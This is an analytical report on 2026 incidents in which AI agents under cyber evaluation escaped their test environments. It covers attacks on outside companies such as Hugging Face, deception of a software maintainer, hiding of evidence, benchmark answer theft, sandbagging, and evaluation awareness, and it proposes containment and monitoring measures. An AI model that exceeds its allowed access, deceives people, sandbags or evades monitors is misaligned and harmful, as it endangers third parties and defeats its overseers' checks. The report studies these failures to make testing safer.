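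Less is known about Meta's case. Mann reported for The Information, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed that company's internal systems. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026) and attributed the open connection to a misconfiguration by Irregular. The Next Web's *Meta's AI model hacked a real company during a safety test* (2026) counted Meta's confirmation as the third such admission by a major lab in three weeks.

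Errors in one supplier's tests exposed outsiders to models from three developers. Outside evaluators offer more varied tests than a developer could build alone, but one evaluator's mistake can affect every developer that uses its tests. Anthropic accepts that both companies could have checked the connections beforehand and read more of the transcripts and network logs.

Those unread transcripts also weaken the argument that AISI needed open access to discover that agents would attack outsiders. Anthropic had held a record of one such attack since January. Anyone who had read it would have known, months before AISI's July runs, that an agent with an open internet connection might attack outsiders when its task was blocked.

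### Access meant to be blocked: OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, during an internal hacking test, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment the company had described as highly isolated, then compromised Hugging Face's systems. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, were looking for the answers to ExploitGym, the benchmark used in the test. The attack therefore also made the test invalid as a measure of what they could do unaided.

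The attack was on quite a different scale from the other incidents. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a comparison of the year's incidents by two Georgetown University researchers, reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack, which no human directed. Around 1,200 agents used a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages in five days.

Hugging Face's security team detected the intrusion and stopped it. OpenAI's team had noticed unusual activity, but according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were hacking Hugging Face. OpenAI later found that the agents had also used four accounts on other companies' services.

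This incident is stronger evidence of capability than anything in the AISI or Irregular cases, because the agents defeated serious security at two companies. OpenAI took it to mean that the abilities AISI had measured on simulated networks also apply in real settings. If that is correct, AISI's simulated tests had already revealed the danger that the real attack later confirmed.

Failing a range was less informative about what a model could do outside it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at AISI's Zero Energy range, yet it was among the models that broke into a real company. The comparison is loose because the break-in also involved a stronger model and hundreds of other agents. If the number of agents and their cooperation made the difference, an evaluator could investigate that by running many agents together in a sealed environment, without involving outside companies.

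A sealed environment also has to hold an agent whose hacking ability the evaluator does not yet know, and the agents that evaluators most need to measure are the ones most likely to break out. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that, with current systems, AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. It also reported that researchers believe better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

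Agents that were meant to have more access did not cause more harm. AISI gave its agents the most freedom and found no resulting harm, while OpenAI tried to give its models the least and they compromised another company. This doesn't show that open access is safer, because AISI was fortunate in the maintainer its agent chose, and its agents could have done more damage if they had tried easier targets. Isolation is still useful despite OpenAI's experience. Anthropic believes that its own incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and that is probably right, since its agents got out through a connection that somebody had left open.

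### What the agents had been told

Evaluators who can't rely entirely on a barrier can also tell the agent what it may interact with. AISI's prompt set a scope for attacks but gave no rules for using the internet. Anthropic's prompts set no scope and wrongly described the agent as offline.

Falsely telling the agent that it had no internet access probably made matters worse, because an agent that believes this can easily assume that any real system it finds is part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly explained the scope. AISI's experience gives some reason to doubt this, because its agents had been told which networks to attack and still went elsewhere. But neither evaluator gave instructions that were both complete and accurate, so the incidents don't show how well such instructions would have worked.

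Anthropic tested this afterwards by replaying parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with an added message restating the scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the message was the last thing it had read. It stopped in only 40% when the message came three turns earlier. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours, so a rule in the opening prompt would have been much further back. But the replays began near points where the model had taken harmful actions, and a rule given before it started might have kept it from choosing a plan that involved them.

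Anthropic also changed its view of the models' part in the incidents. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make a model behave as its developers intend. It withdrew that judgement in September, after experiments on what the models believed suggested that their reasoning was biased towards carrying on. The most encouraging detail in July was that the internal research model had stopped by itself, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

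### Why the rates cannot be compared

Calculating incident rates from the published totals leads to very different conclusions about which tests, or which company's models, are the most dangerous.

| Count | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: 10 runs with unsanctioned actions | 122 runs on two ranges | 1 in 12 |
| Anthropic, July: 6 runs with unauthorised access | 141,006 runs that might have reached the internet | 1 in 23,500 |
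| Anthropic, September: 7 runs with unauthorised access | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 69 million |

The incident rates are a poor measure of how dangerous the tests were, because they depend on which runs are counted. AISI's rate was nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's July rate, but every agent in AISI's runs had an internet connection and permission to use it, while Anthropic's totals include runs in which the agent never found a way out or solved its task without looking for one. Anthropic's September rate is thousands of times lower than its July rate, despite including an extra incident, because Anthropic had searched far more transcripts. A useful rate would divide incidents by a different total, such as the number of runs in which an agent had a live connection and could not complete its task by the intended route.

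The organisations also counted different things. AISI included actions such as opening accounts with outside services, whereas Anthropic reported cases in which a model gained access to someone else's systems. By Anthropic's standard, AISI's count would be smaller. The attack on Hugging Face can count as one incident or as 700, one for each agent involved. Treating it as 700 separate decisions to attack would be misleading, though, because the agents were helping one another.

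Comparing models within AISI's runs is fairer, because Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol worked on the same ranges. The counts were nine of 43 runs for Mythos 5 and one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a noticeable difference. But later agents could build on what earlier ones had left behind, and the faulty prompts affected only some of the runs. The difference is a good reason to investigate Mythos 5 further, as AISI and Anthropic have both done, but it is not an estimate of how often the model would attack strangers elsewhere.

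Even the same model behaved differently in different tests. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 never tried to hide evidence of its actions in Irregular's test, but in AISI's test it edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it. The model had reason to hide its actions from the maintainer and the people who questioned the code, but not from the automated scanners that installed its software in Irregular's test.

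The total number of incidents also can't be determined. Lemieux and Abouzeid warn that their record includes only cases that somebody noticed and disclosed, so it can't show how often agents behave this way. A company that searches its records thoroughly and publishes the results will appear to have more incidents than one that does neither. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an independent laboratory's finding that agents doing ordinary data-retrieval tasks had probed public data providers for weaknesses as early as March. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a September report that a Google model had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems.

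Independent reviews have covered only part of this record. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating the Hugging Face attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so most of the wider account comes from OpenAI.

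Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents over an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents occurred. In November, AISI was also sharing its transcripts with METR for an independent review. While gathering material for METR, Anthropic discovered the overlooked transcripts and, with them, the January attack, which changed the incident count.

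## How an agent's belief that its surroundings are real or simulated affects the result

Some of the agents that attacked outsiders in 2026 had a live internet connection but wrote in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. Real access therefore doesn't ensure that an agent will treat its surroundings as real. An agent's conclusion about its surroundings can change the result of a test, even if that conclusion is wrong. Researchers can only infer what an agent believes from what it writes, what it does and, with difficulty, its internal activity, and these do not always agree.

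### Two suspicions with opposite effects

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, correct or not, that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish it from simulation awareness, in which a model reasons that the services or people around it are artificial. A model that thinks a company is simulated may attack it without hesitation because it believes nobody would be hurt, so a test can overstate how often the model would attack a real one. A test can also understate the danger, because a model that thinks evaluators are checking its conduct may behave unusually well.

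Both of these errors concern propensity. In a capability test, an agent that thinks nothing is real will usually still try as hard as the evaluator wants, and capture-the-flag prompts state that the task is an exercise. But other beliefs about the test can distort a capability score. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, explains that a model might sandbag because it expects a high score to lead to retraining or a withdrawn release. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, add that a model that knows a task is a test can use that knowledge to cheat, which raises its score.

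| What the model concludes | Likely error in a capability test | Likely error in a propensity test |
|---|---|---|
| A high score will have bad consequences | Score too low, if the model fails on purpose | Little direct effect |
| The task comes from a known benchmark | Score too high, if the model finds the answers | Little direct effect |
| Evaluators are checking its conduct | Score too low, if the model refuses | Conduct looks too good |
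| Nothing around it is real | Usually small | Conduct looks too bad |

### How well models can tell a test from real use

Models are fairly good at recognising tests when researchers ask them directly. Li and colleagues showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked questions about where each came from. Given one transcript of each kind, picked at random, the best model (Claude Opus 4.6) rated the test as more test-like 89% of the time. The weakest models managed 76%, and guessing would give 50%. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, the newest from each company did best. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound on how well models recognise tests without being asked, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to notice one by itself.

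Evaluators also check a model's reasoning for unprompted suspicion that it might be in a test. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered this possibility in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. The rate was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with a lot of autonomy, where evaluators most need the model to behave naturally.

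A lack of written suspicion is only weak evidence that an agent believes its surroundings are real, though. O'Brien cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned the possibility in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them less often (72%) but mentioned the possibility more often (11%). *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring such awareness in open models and found that the results were barely correlated, so an evaluator can infer little about the other measures from a low rate on one.

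Better simulations can remove many of the clues that an agent is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which another AI model played the user and invented the output of every command. The team ran tasks from AISI staff's real Claude Code sessions in the simulation, then showed models a real and a simulated transcript and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than chance. The best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. Evaluators therefore did not need live access to make ordinary coding work look real to these models.

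The simulation was less convincing when the task was unusual. AISI also used it to give models opportunities to sabotage AI safety research, and the models could tell these transcripts from real sessions. They often cited the sensitivity of the work and the high stakes. Souly and colleagues call this task-driven awareness, as distinct from environment-driven awareness, which comes from clues such as implausible tool outputs. A live connection could remove these environmental clues, but an instruction to break into a company's network looks just as odd on the live internet as in a sandbox. Task-driven suspicion does little harm if the same task would also make the model suspicious in real use, but it becomes a problem when agents meet such tasks mainly in tests.

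The result on coding sessions also may not hold for newer models, since the four models in that study date from 2025. In AISI's later simulated hacking exercises, which also used an AI model to invent the responses, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the other models in less than 10%.

An agent can recognise that it is being tested in a sealed environment too. The sandboxed agent that identified AISI by name also concluded that it was inside an evaluation. AISI warns that removing more detail may not solve this, because an agent can take an empty environment as a sign of a test. This favours richer surroundings, but it supports live access only where the evaluator can't put enough convincing material inside the sandbox.

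### Whether suspicious models underperform on purpose

If agents deliberately failed hacking tests because they suspected they were being tested, evaluators would have a serious problem, and a more realistic setting might be part of the solution. Models have done something similar in experiments. O'Brien describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test with a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers but submitted a failing score, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same pattern in other experiments, where models scored lower after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions on their deployment.

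In those experiments, the researchers supplied a motive for failing, which goes well beyond a suspicion that the task is a test. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) is more relevant because it reports that models underperformed more when researchers deliberately strengthened their awareness of being evaluated. But coding performance was largely unaffected. The models' reasoning included plans to underperform, yet they still produced correct code, perhaps because code has to run. Hacking tests also depend on working code, so the finding is mildly encouraging for them. An agent could still fail a cyber range without writing bad code, for instance by giving up early or ignoring a promising machine.

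How a model behaves when it suspects a test seems to depend on the kind of test it suspects. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports a correlation between suspecting a capability test and complying, but does not establish that the suspicion causes the compliance. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models reacted more strongly to safety tests than to capability tests, but describes the evidence on whether awareness changes behaviour as mixed. If this pattern holds, an agent that correctly identifies a capture-the-flag task as a test of its hacking skill is more likely to attempt it than to hold back.

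None of these works shows an agent deliberately failing on a hacking range because it suspected it was being tested. The agents in the 2026 incidents instead kept trying for many hours and turned to outside systems when they failed against their own targets. A more cautious model could still sandbag, and that would presumably be harder to spot.

In one documented case, awareness also raised a score. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes Claude Opus 4.6 taking BrowseComp, a test of web research. When ordinary searching failed, the model inferred that it was in an evaluation, identified which one, and decrypted the answer key. It succeeded on two of 1,266 problems and tried on 16 others. Two problems barely change the total, but the score would be meaningless if a model did this routinely.

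### Replaying the incidents with altered evidence

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) offers the most direct evidence on how an agent's beliefs affect its behavior. The researchers cut a transcript at an important decision, changed something the model had read or written, and let the model continue from that point many times. When a replay lasted more than one step, another Claude model simulated the responses of the computers the agent tried to contact, so the replays touched no outside system. A grading model counted how often the agent still took the harmful action. If the agent behaves differently in two sets of replays that differ in only one piece of evidence, that evidence is probably the reason.

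The internal research model stopped attacking a real company within ten actions in 5.5% of unaltered replays. When the researchers changed the company's name or other details to look fictitious, it never did so. When they wrote the opening of the model's reasoning themselves, it stopped in 0% of replays if the opening called the internet simulated and in 100% if it called the target real.

This model's behavior clearly depended on whether it treated the target as real, but the 100% figure comes from inserting the conclusion into its reasoning. In the unaltered replays, the model nearly always continued even though a real company's name was present. A neutral opening also raised the rate, to 14%, so some of the effect may come simply from interrupting the model.

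We can't infer from the low rate over ten actions how long the attack would have lasted. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions (1 − 0.945^10) and about a 90% chance within 400. But if it had settled on a fixed view of its surroundings, the attack could have continued indefinitely. Anthropic says it does not know which is closer to the truth.

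In further replays, the researchers told the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It then always gave up within four turns of discovering that its original target had shut down.

Anthropic also added different pieces of evidence to the transcript of Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company and measured how often the model went on to interact with the company's site.

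| Evidence added to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned, or tried to get past a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access is not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The registration record made the company look more real but hardly changed anything, because the model already thought the company was real. When asked at various points during the attack, it said the company was real 89% of the time and that it had authorisation 75% of the time. It usually explained that the organisers had probably arranged for a real company to take part. The notice cast doubt on that assumption and cut the more harmful actions by about nine-tenths. To get a natural result from this model,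 an evaluator would have had to get the signs of permission right, and making the target more realistic would have achieved very little.

Claude Mythos 5 responded differently again. When it was about to commit to publishing its malicious software, stronger evidence of a real internet raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It continued beyond its sandbox in roughly 45% of replays either way. In one replay, it noted that the site looked either real or like a very complete simulation, and added that it was "proceeding regardless". It gave up the original plan in every replay only when the output included an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload the software in 22% of replays.

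When it had no task to finish, Mythos 5 could often recognise evidence that a system was real. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the attack, the model had clearly said so for 1% of them.

AISI found an even wider gap between what Mythos 5 said and what it did. In an investigation published on the same day as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary of earlier work that the agent relied on during its long task. They added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four clarifications, the model would usually say, if asked, that an attack was out of scope and would cause harm, but it continued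 the attack in every replay even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 replays.

These experiments have weaknesses. The invented responses may not match what the real systems would have returned. A replay begins with the agent's earlier actions in its memory, so the agent may partly be continuing a course it would not choose if it started fresh. AISI also left GPT-6 Astra out of its main replay results because the model so often said that its surroundings were simulated.

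Still, the replays make it hard to argue that evaluators need live targets to study how agents naturally behave. The agents in the original runs were on the live internet, yet several reasoned that it was simulated. Mythos 5 sometimes told AISI that the 2026 date was a sign of a simulation, although Anthropic had released the model that June. Anthropic suggests that training may be partly responsible, because many training tasks are simulated and a model that assumes so is usually right. In one such task, Mythos 5 paid with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. A live test of a model with this habit would put strangers at risk and might still record how it behaves when it believes it is in a simulation.

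### Re-creating the attacks in a simulation

Replays start in the middle of an attack, so Anthropic also built simulations that start from the beginning. An AI auditor set up hacking exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and played the people and services the agent met on a simulated internet. The researchers counted a run as severely harmful if the agent, for example, faked an identity, planted malicious code, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

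AISI's simulated exercises covered 100 scenarios, and the agent began each one with a record of failed attempts. Four of the eight models AISI tested also appear in Anthropic's results.

| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful action | AISI: attempted delivery of malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

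Both sets of simulations reproduced the conduct seen in the incidents, and in both, Mythos 5 showed this conduct far more than the other models in the table. A simulation can therefore reveal that an agent will attack outsiders without involving any real ones, once the testers know which conditions bring the behaviour out. Anthropic did not know those conditions before the incidents. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its scope, and its checks before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe.

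The percentages are much less reliable. Opus 5's rate is about 30 times higher in Anthropic's column than in AISI's. The gap reflects differences in what the two teams counted and how they built their scenarios. AISI's runs of Opus 4.8 also often ended early because the model had used up its memory for the task. In AISI's live runs in July, Mythos 5 went out of scope about one time in five, well below either simulated figure.

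Anthropic gives several reasons for caution about its own rates. The auditor tries to bring out bad behaviour, so it probably produces more of it than a fixed test would. Nobody knows how often an agent in ordinary use faces an impossible task with unclear permissions. And an agent that concludes it is in a simulation is correct, which makes its conduct harder to judge. In every run where a model did severe harm, the model treated something as fake in its reasoning. In about three-quarters of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as fake. In the rest, it accepted that the systems were real but described the people as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they said they were in a simulation, and Anthropic admits that its auditor may have given them good grounds for saying so.

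A re-creation of an attack can also produce a negative result. Anthropic staged a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of the released Claude models it tested carried it out. A version of Opus 4.8 that the company had deliberately trained in ways that encourage cheating did so in 38% of runs. The experiment didn't include the OpenAI models that carried out the original attack, so it can't show whether they would have done the same in the simulation.

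Anthropic doubts that tests before release will ever catch every such failure. A model might misbehave in an enormous range of situations, and tests cover only those that somebody thought to build. More capable models may get better at recognising tests and behave well only in them. Their actions may also become too sophisticated for a simulated environment to respond to convincingly. A live connection would help most with the last of these problems, because the responses would come from real systems, but evaluators would still have to work out which situations to try.

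### Better conduct or better recognition

The newer Claude models attacked less often in both teams' simulations, but AISI is not sure that this is progress. In its scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while later Claude models raised it much more often. The newer models may be behaving better, recognizing the test better, or both.

Suppose two models have the same dispositions. Each attacks outsiders in 5% of runs when it treats them as real, 40% when it treats them as simulated, and 1% when it suspects its conduct is being checked. The only difference is that the newer model is more likely to suspect it is being tested.

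| How the model treats the situation | Attack rate | Share of older model's runs | Share of newer model's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| As real | 5% | 60% | 10% |
| As simulated | 40% | 38% | 5% |
| As a check on its conduct | 1% | 2% | 85% |
| Measured attack rate | | 18% | 3% |

If both models treated almost every target outside a test as real, each would attack about 5% of the time. The test overstated the older model's propensity to attack, at 18%, and understated the newer one's, at 3%. An evaluator who saw that drop might wrongly report that the company had nearly solved the problem.

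METR raised a similar concern in its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of the alignment assessment. METR also said it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use after release that had passed without a major incident.

The effect of suspicion on behavior is less certain than the invented example implies. *SayDo* (2026), a study of AI models controlling simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models differed in the same direction. Yet suspicion did not appear to influence outcomes systematically. In one episode, the model reasoned that the right response to a test might be to refuse a dangerous pour, but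 then decided that it was probably meant to pour, and did so.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model has said its surroundings are simulated. Models also said this about real surroundings in the incidents, and OpenAI found simulation awareness in 0.76% of traffic from its staff's everyday use of its models. An agent that attacks whenever it believes its targets are fake is dangerous if it is sometimes wrong. Good conduct deserves much less weight when the model has recognised the test, because the model may behave differently when it thinks nobody is checking.

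## Ways to keep realism while limiting access

Anthropic and AISI both re-created the behavior seen in the 2026 incidents without connecting an agent to the internet. This counts against premise 3, the claim that no stand-in can supply what a sealed test leaves out. But those simulations examined how agents behave, and a simulated reply doesn't reliably show whether an attack would have worked. To measure ability, evaluators can use other substitutes for an open connection, each of which restores a different part of the outside world.

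| Substitute | Realism it keeps | What it loses | Who is still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored copies of software and web pages | Real tools and documentation | Anything newer than the copy or left out of it | Nobody outside, if the store has no connection of its own |
| Approved list of sites | Current tools and documentation | Sites the evaluator did not expect the agent to need | Operators and users of the listed sites |
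| Mocked service | The steps and error messages of the real service | Secret checks and decisions by staff | Nobody outside |
| Service simulated by a language model | A reply to almost anything the agent tries | Reliable technical results | Nobody outside |
| People who agree to be targets | Unscripted human reactions | The reactions of people who suspect nothing | Participants and their contacts |
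| Live network whose owner consents | Real software and years of accumulated oddities | Suppliers, and often staff and normal defences | The owner and its customers |

### Copies of software stores and web pages

An evaluator can build an internal store of software packages in two ways. A fetching store downloads a package from the public registry when an agent asks for it, so the agent can get nearly any public package, but the store has to be online. A frozen store holds only what the evaluator copied beforehand. OpenAI used a fetching store in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and its models got past the store. An agent that broke into a frozen store on an isolated machine would find no route to the internet from it.

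The evaluator can also save web pages in a frozen collection, including manuals, reports of known flaws and public attack code, for the agent to search instead of the live web. This is better for measurement than a live connection because every model gets the same pages, even if the web changes between tests. The evaluator can also leave out published solutions, so the agent can do the research a human attacker would do without finding the answers.

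Tools that nobody thought to copy are a harder problem, since unforeseen omissions were the strongest support for premise 3. A sealed test can often reveal these gaps by itself. An agent that needs a missing package will usually try to fetch it, so the evaluator can record the failed request, add the package to the store and repeat the run. If the store meets every request in 60 consecutive runs, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of similar runs would include a request it can't meet. (For an event that has never occurred, the usual rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its rate at three divided by the number of runs.) The method fails if the agent doesn't try to fetch what it needs, perhaps because it was told in its prompt that it is offline. A stronger model may also need things that earlier models never requested.

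### Approved lists of sites

Where copying is impractical, the evaluator can allow connections only to named sites. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends a strict approved list where possible, with a monitored gateway for any network access that a test requires.

The July incident at AISI shows why a list of approved sites is not enough. Almost any list for downloading hacking tools would include GitHub, where Mythos 5 tried to deceive a project's maintainer. The list would have stopped that attack only if it had also limited the agent to reading. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside network providers. A list would have done more to prevent that, because a list of tool sources would not need to include those companies.

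### Mocked services and services simulated by a language model

Mocks are least realistic where the real company would make a judgement. Some payment companies narrow that gap by running test versions of their own services, which software developers use to check their code with made-up card numbers. These versions give an evaluator the company's own forms and error messages, but usually not its fraud checks, and the agent needs an approved connection to the company's test server.

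Mocks also go out of date. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*, from 2024, advises test designers to consider how much work an evaluation will need to stay relevant and how soon models will outgrow it. A mock adds to that work because its builder has to update it whenever the real service changes.

An evaluator can have a language model simulate all the services an agent uses instead of building each one separately. ToolEmu, a research system from 2023, was an early example that simulated an agent's tools. When the agent issues a command, the simulating model reads it along with a description of the scenario and writes what a real computer, website or person might have sent back. This keeps the agent's commands from running and its messages from leaving the test.

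AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a recent use of this method. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI switched off the model's cyber classifiers and tested it with Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole exercise. GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, and its actions included creating fake identities to deceive developers. Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026) gives the attack rate. AISI apparently did this work while its highest-risk cyber tests were on hold, since it published the result three days before announcing that it could resume most evaluation activity.

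Unlike an ordinary mock, a simulated exercise can respond to plans that nobody anticipated. But the simulating model decides whether an attack works. If an agent sends attack code with a subtle mistake, the simulator may report success even though the code would have no effect on a real server. The method therefore suits tests of propensity much better than tests of hacking ability.

Evaluators could combine the two approaches by running the technical part on real virtual machines and having a language model play only the people, such as a project's maintainer or a company's support staff. The agent's code would then have to work, and the simulated people could still question it. Real machines would also remove some of the clues that led GPT-6 Astra to say so often that its tool results were fabricated. Evaluators would still have to guess how suspicious a real maintainer would be.

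### People and networks that agree to take part

Irregular lists social engineering, which means getting people to act against their own interests, as a separate type of cyber test. ARC Evals used volunteers and its own employees as phishing victims in 2023, but a larger study could produce more natural reactions. Participants might get dummy accounts to protect and agree to receive deceptive messages at some unannounced time over the next few months. The delay would make them less alert, though probably still more alert than people who hadn't agreed to take part.

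If 12 of 100 participants gave away a password, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 7% to 20%. That range is wide, but it is based on more people than the TaskRabbit run, which showed only one person's reaction, or AISI's incident, which showed only a few. The evaluator could also send every message through a server that delivers only to participants. The remaining risk would be to the participants and anyone they forwarded a message to.

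A consenting owner can offer an entire network, as the university did for the test of ARTEMIS. But consent covers only what the owner controls, so a company can't agree to an attack on behalf of its software suppliers or customers. A staging copy, like the one AISI attacked in its study of its own research platform, keeps the real configuration without the users' data. The owner can also let an agent go further on a copy than on the original, because any damage is easy to repair.

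### Conditions on a live connection

An evaluator who finds all of these substitutes inadequate can still limit how the agent uses a live connection. The prompt can set rules for the connection as well as the target, which AISI's July prompt did not do. Such rules could, for example, allow the agent to download public tools but forbid it to create accounts, post anything or contact anyone.

Anthropic asks its testing partners to write access limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the evaluator has misconfigured the network. Whoever is watching the run can also check it against the written scope.

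Instructions can't be the only barrier. In *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, the Australian government cautions against relying solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 sometimes attacked the maintainer despite an added instruction not to.

Agents also need a way to give up. Anthropic's partner requirements, published in August, do not include one, but the company's later replays suggest that an exit without penalty can make a large difference when the environment has failed. An exit may lower capability scores, because an agent could use it on a task it would have solved with more effort. Evaluators can handle this by recording the agent's reason, checking whether the environment had failed, and counting the run as a failure only if it had not.

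Whether an agent will give up matters less if its task works as intended. Anthropic requires partners to confirm that a challenge is solvable in principle, and AISI is adding checks that its tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. The incidents suggest that such checks should be repeated during the run. One of Anthropic's agents made its own target unreachable, and another's target shut down after 24 hours. An inspection at the start would have missed both problems. A program that tests the target every few minutes could pause the run if the target stops responding. Even then, a task that is solvable in principle can be far too hard for a particular agent, which may look for other routes just as if the task were impossible.

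Fictional companies, people and web addresses should match nothing real. A search before the test would catch most coincidences, but somebody may register a matching address later. Evaluators can prevent this by using endings that internet standards reserve for testing, such as ".test", which nobody can register. However, these look artificial and may make the agent more likely to conclude that its whole environment is simulated. Alternatively, evaluators can buy an ordinary address and keep control of it, which costs little and looks natural. The simulated company's documents need the same check, because Mythos 5 found the name of a real software registry in one of them.

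### Watching a run and stopping it

AISI noticed its agents' behaviour after three days, through monitoring not designed for evaluations. A monitor that only raises an alarm afterwards can limit further damage but can't undo a message or an attack. Anthropic now uses a classifier in its internal cyber evaluations to detect attempts to escape the test environment and unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic asks partners to monitor the model's reasoning and network activity as well as its actions.

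Järviniemi and colleagues warn that models often give invalid justifications for their actions, which could make monitoring harder. If an agent wrongly concludes that "this maintainer is simulated", a monitor that reads its reasoning may accept the claim too. A rule that blocks any message to an unlisted site applies regardless of what the agent believes.

A strict monitor can also spoil the measurement by stopping harmless runs. The Claude Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely included about 1,800 actions against the simulated target. If a monitor wrongly flags one action in 1,000 and ends the run each time, it will stop about 83% of harmless runs of that length (1 − 0.999^1,800). At one false alarm in 10,000 actions, it will stop about 16%. Evaluators can lose fewer runs by pausing a flagged run until a person has reviewed it. This protects outsiders as well as ending the run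 would, as long as nothing leaves the test during the pause.

Before a run begins, evaluators should decide what would make them stop it, because hope for an interesting result could sway them later. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a written policy that sets out responses to particular scenarios, along with infrastructure that can enforce it automatically. They also recommend that evaluators act on near misses, which are events that caused no incident but created a foreseeable risk of one. The Australian guidance calls for operators to test their emergency shutdown procedures and to give agents short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke.

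Stopping a machine does not remove what an agent has left elsewhere. The US agencies recommend single-use infrastructure and limits on communication between agents, but AISI's agents shared accounts and messages on the public internet, which the next agent could still have found after their machines were deleted.

Fewer live runs also mean fewer chances for harm. Mythos 5 went out of scope in about one in five of its July runs. At that rate, AISI would have prevented about one such case for every five runs it skipped. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that ends testing once an estimate is precise or stable enough. AISI designed it to save computing power, but the same approach would limit exposure in connected tests.

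### What evaluators changed after July 2026

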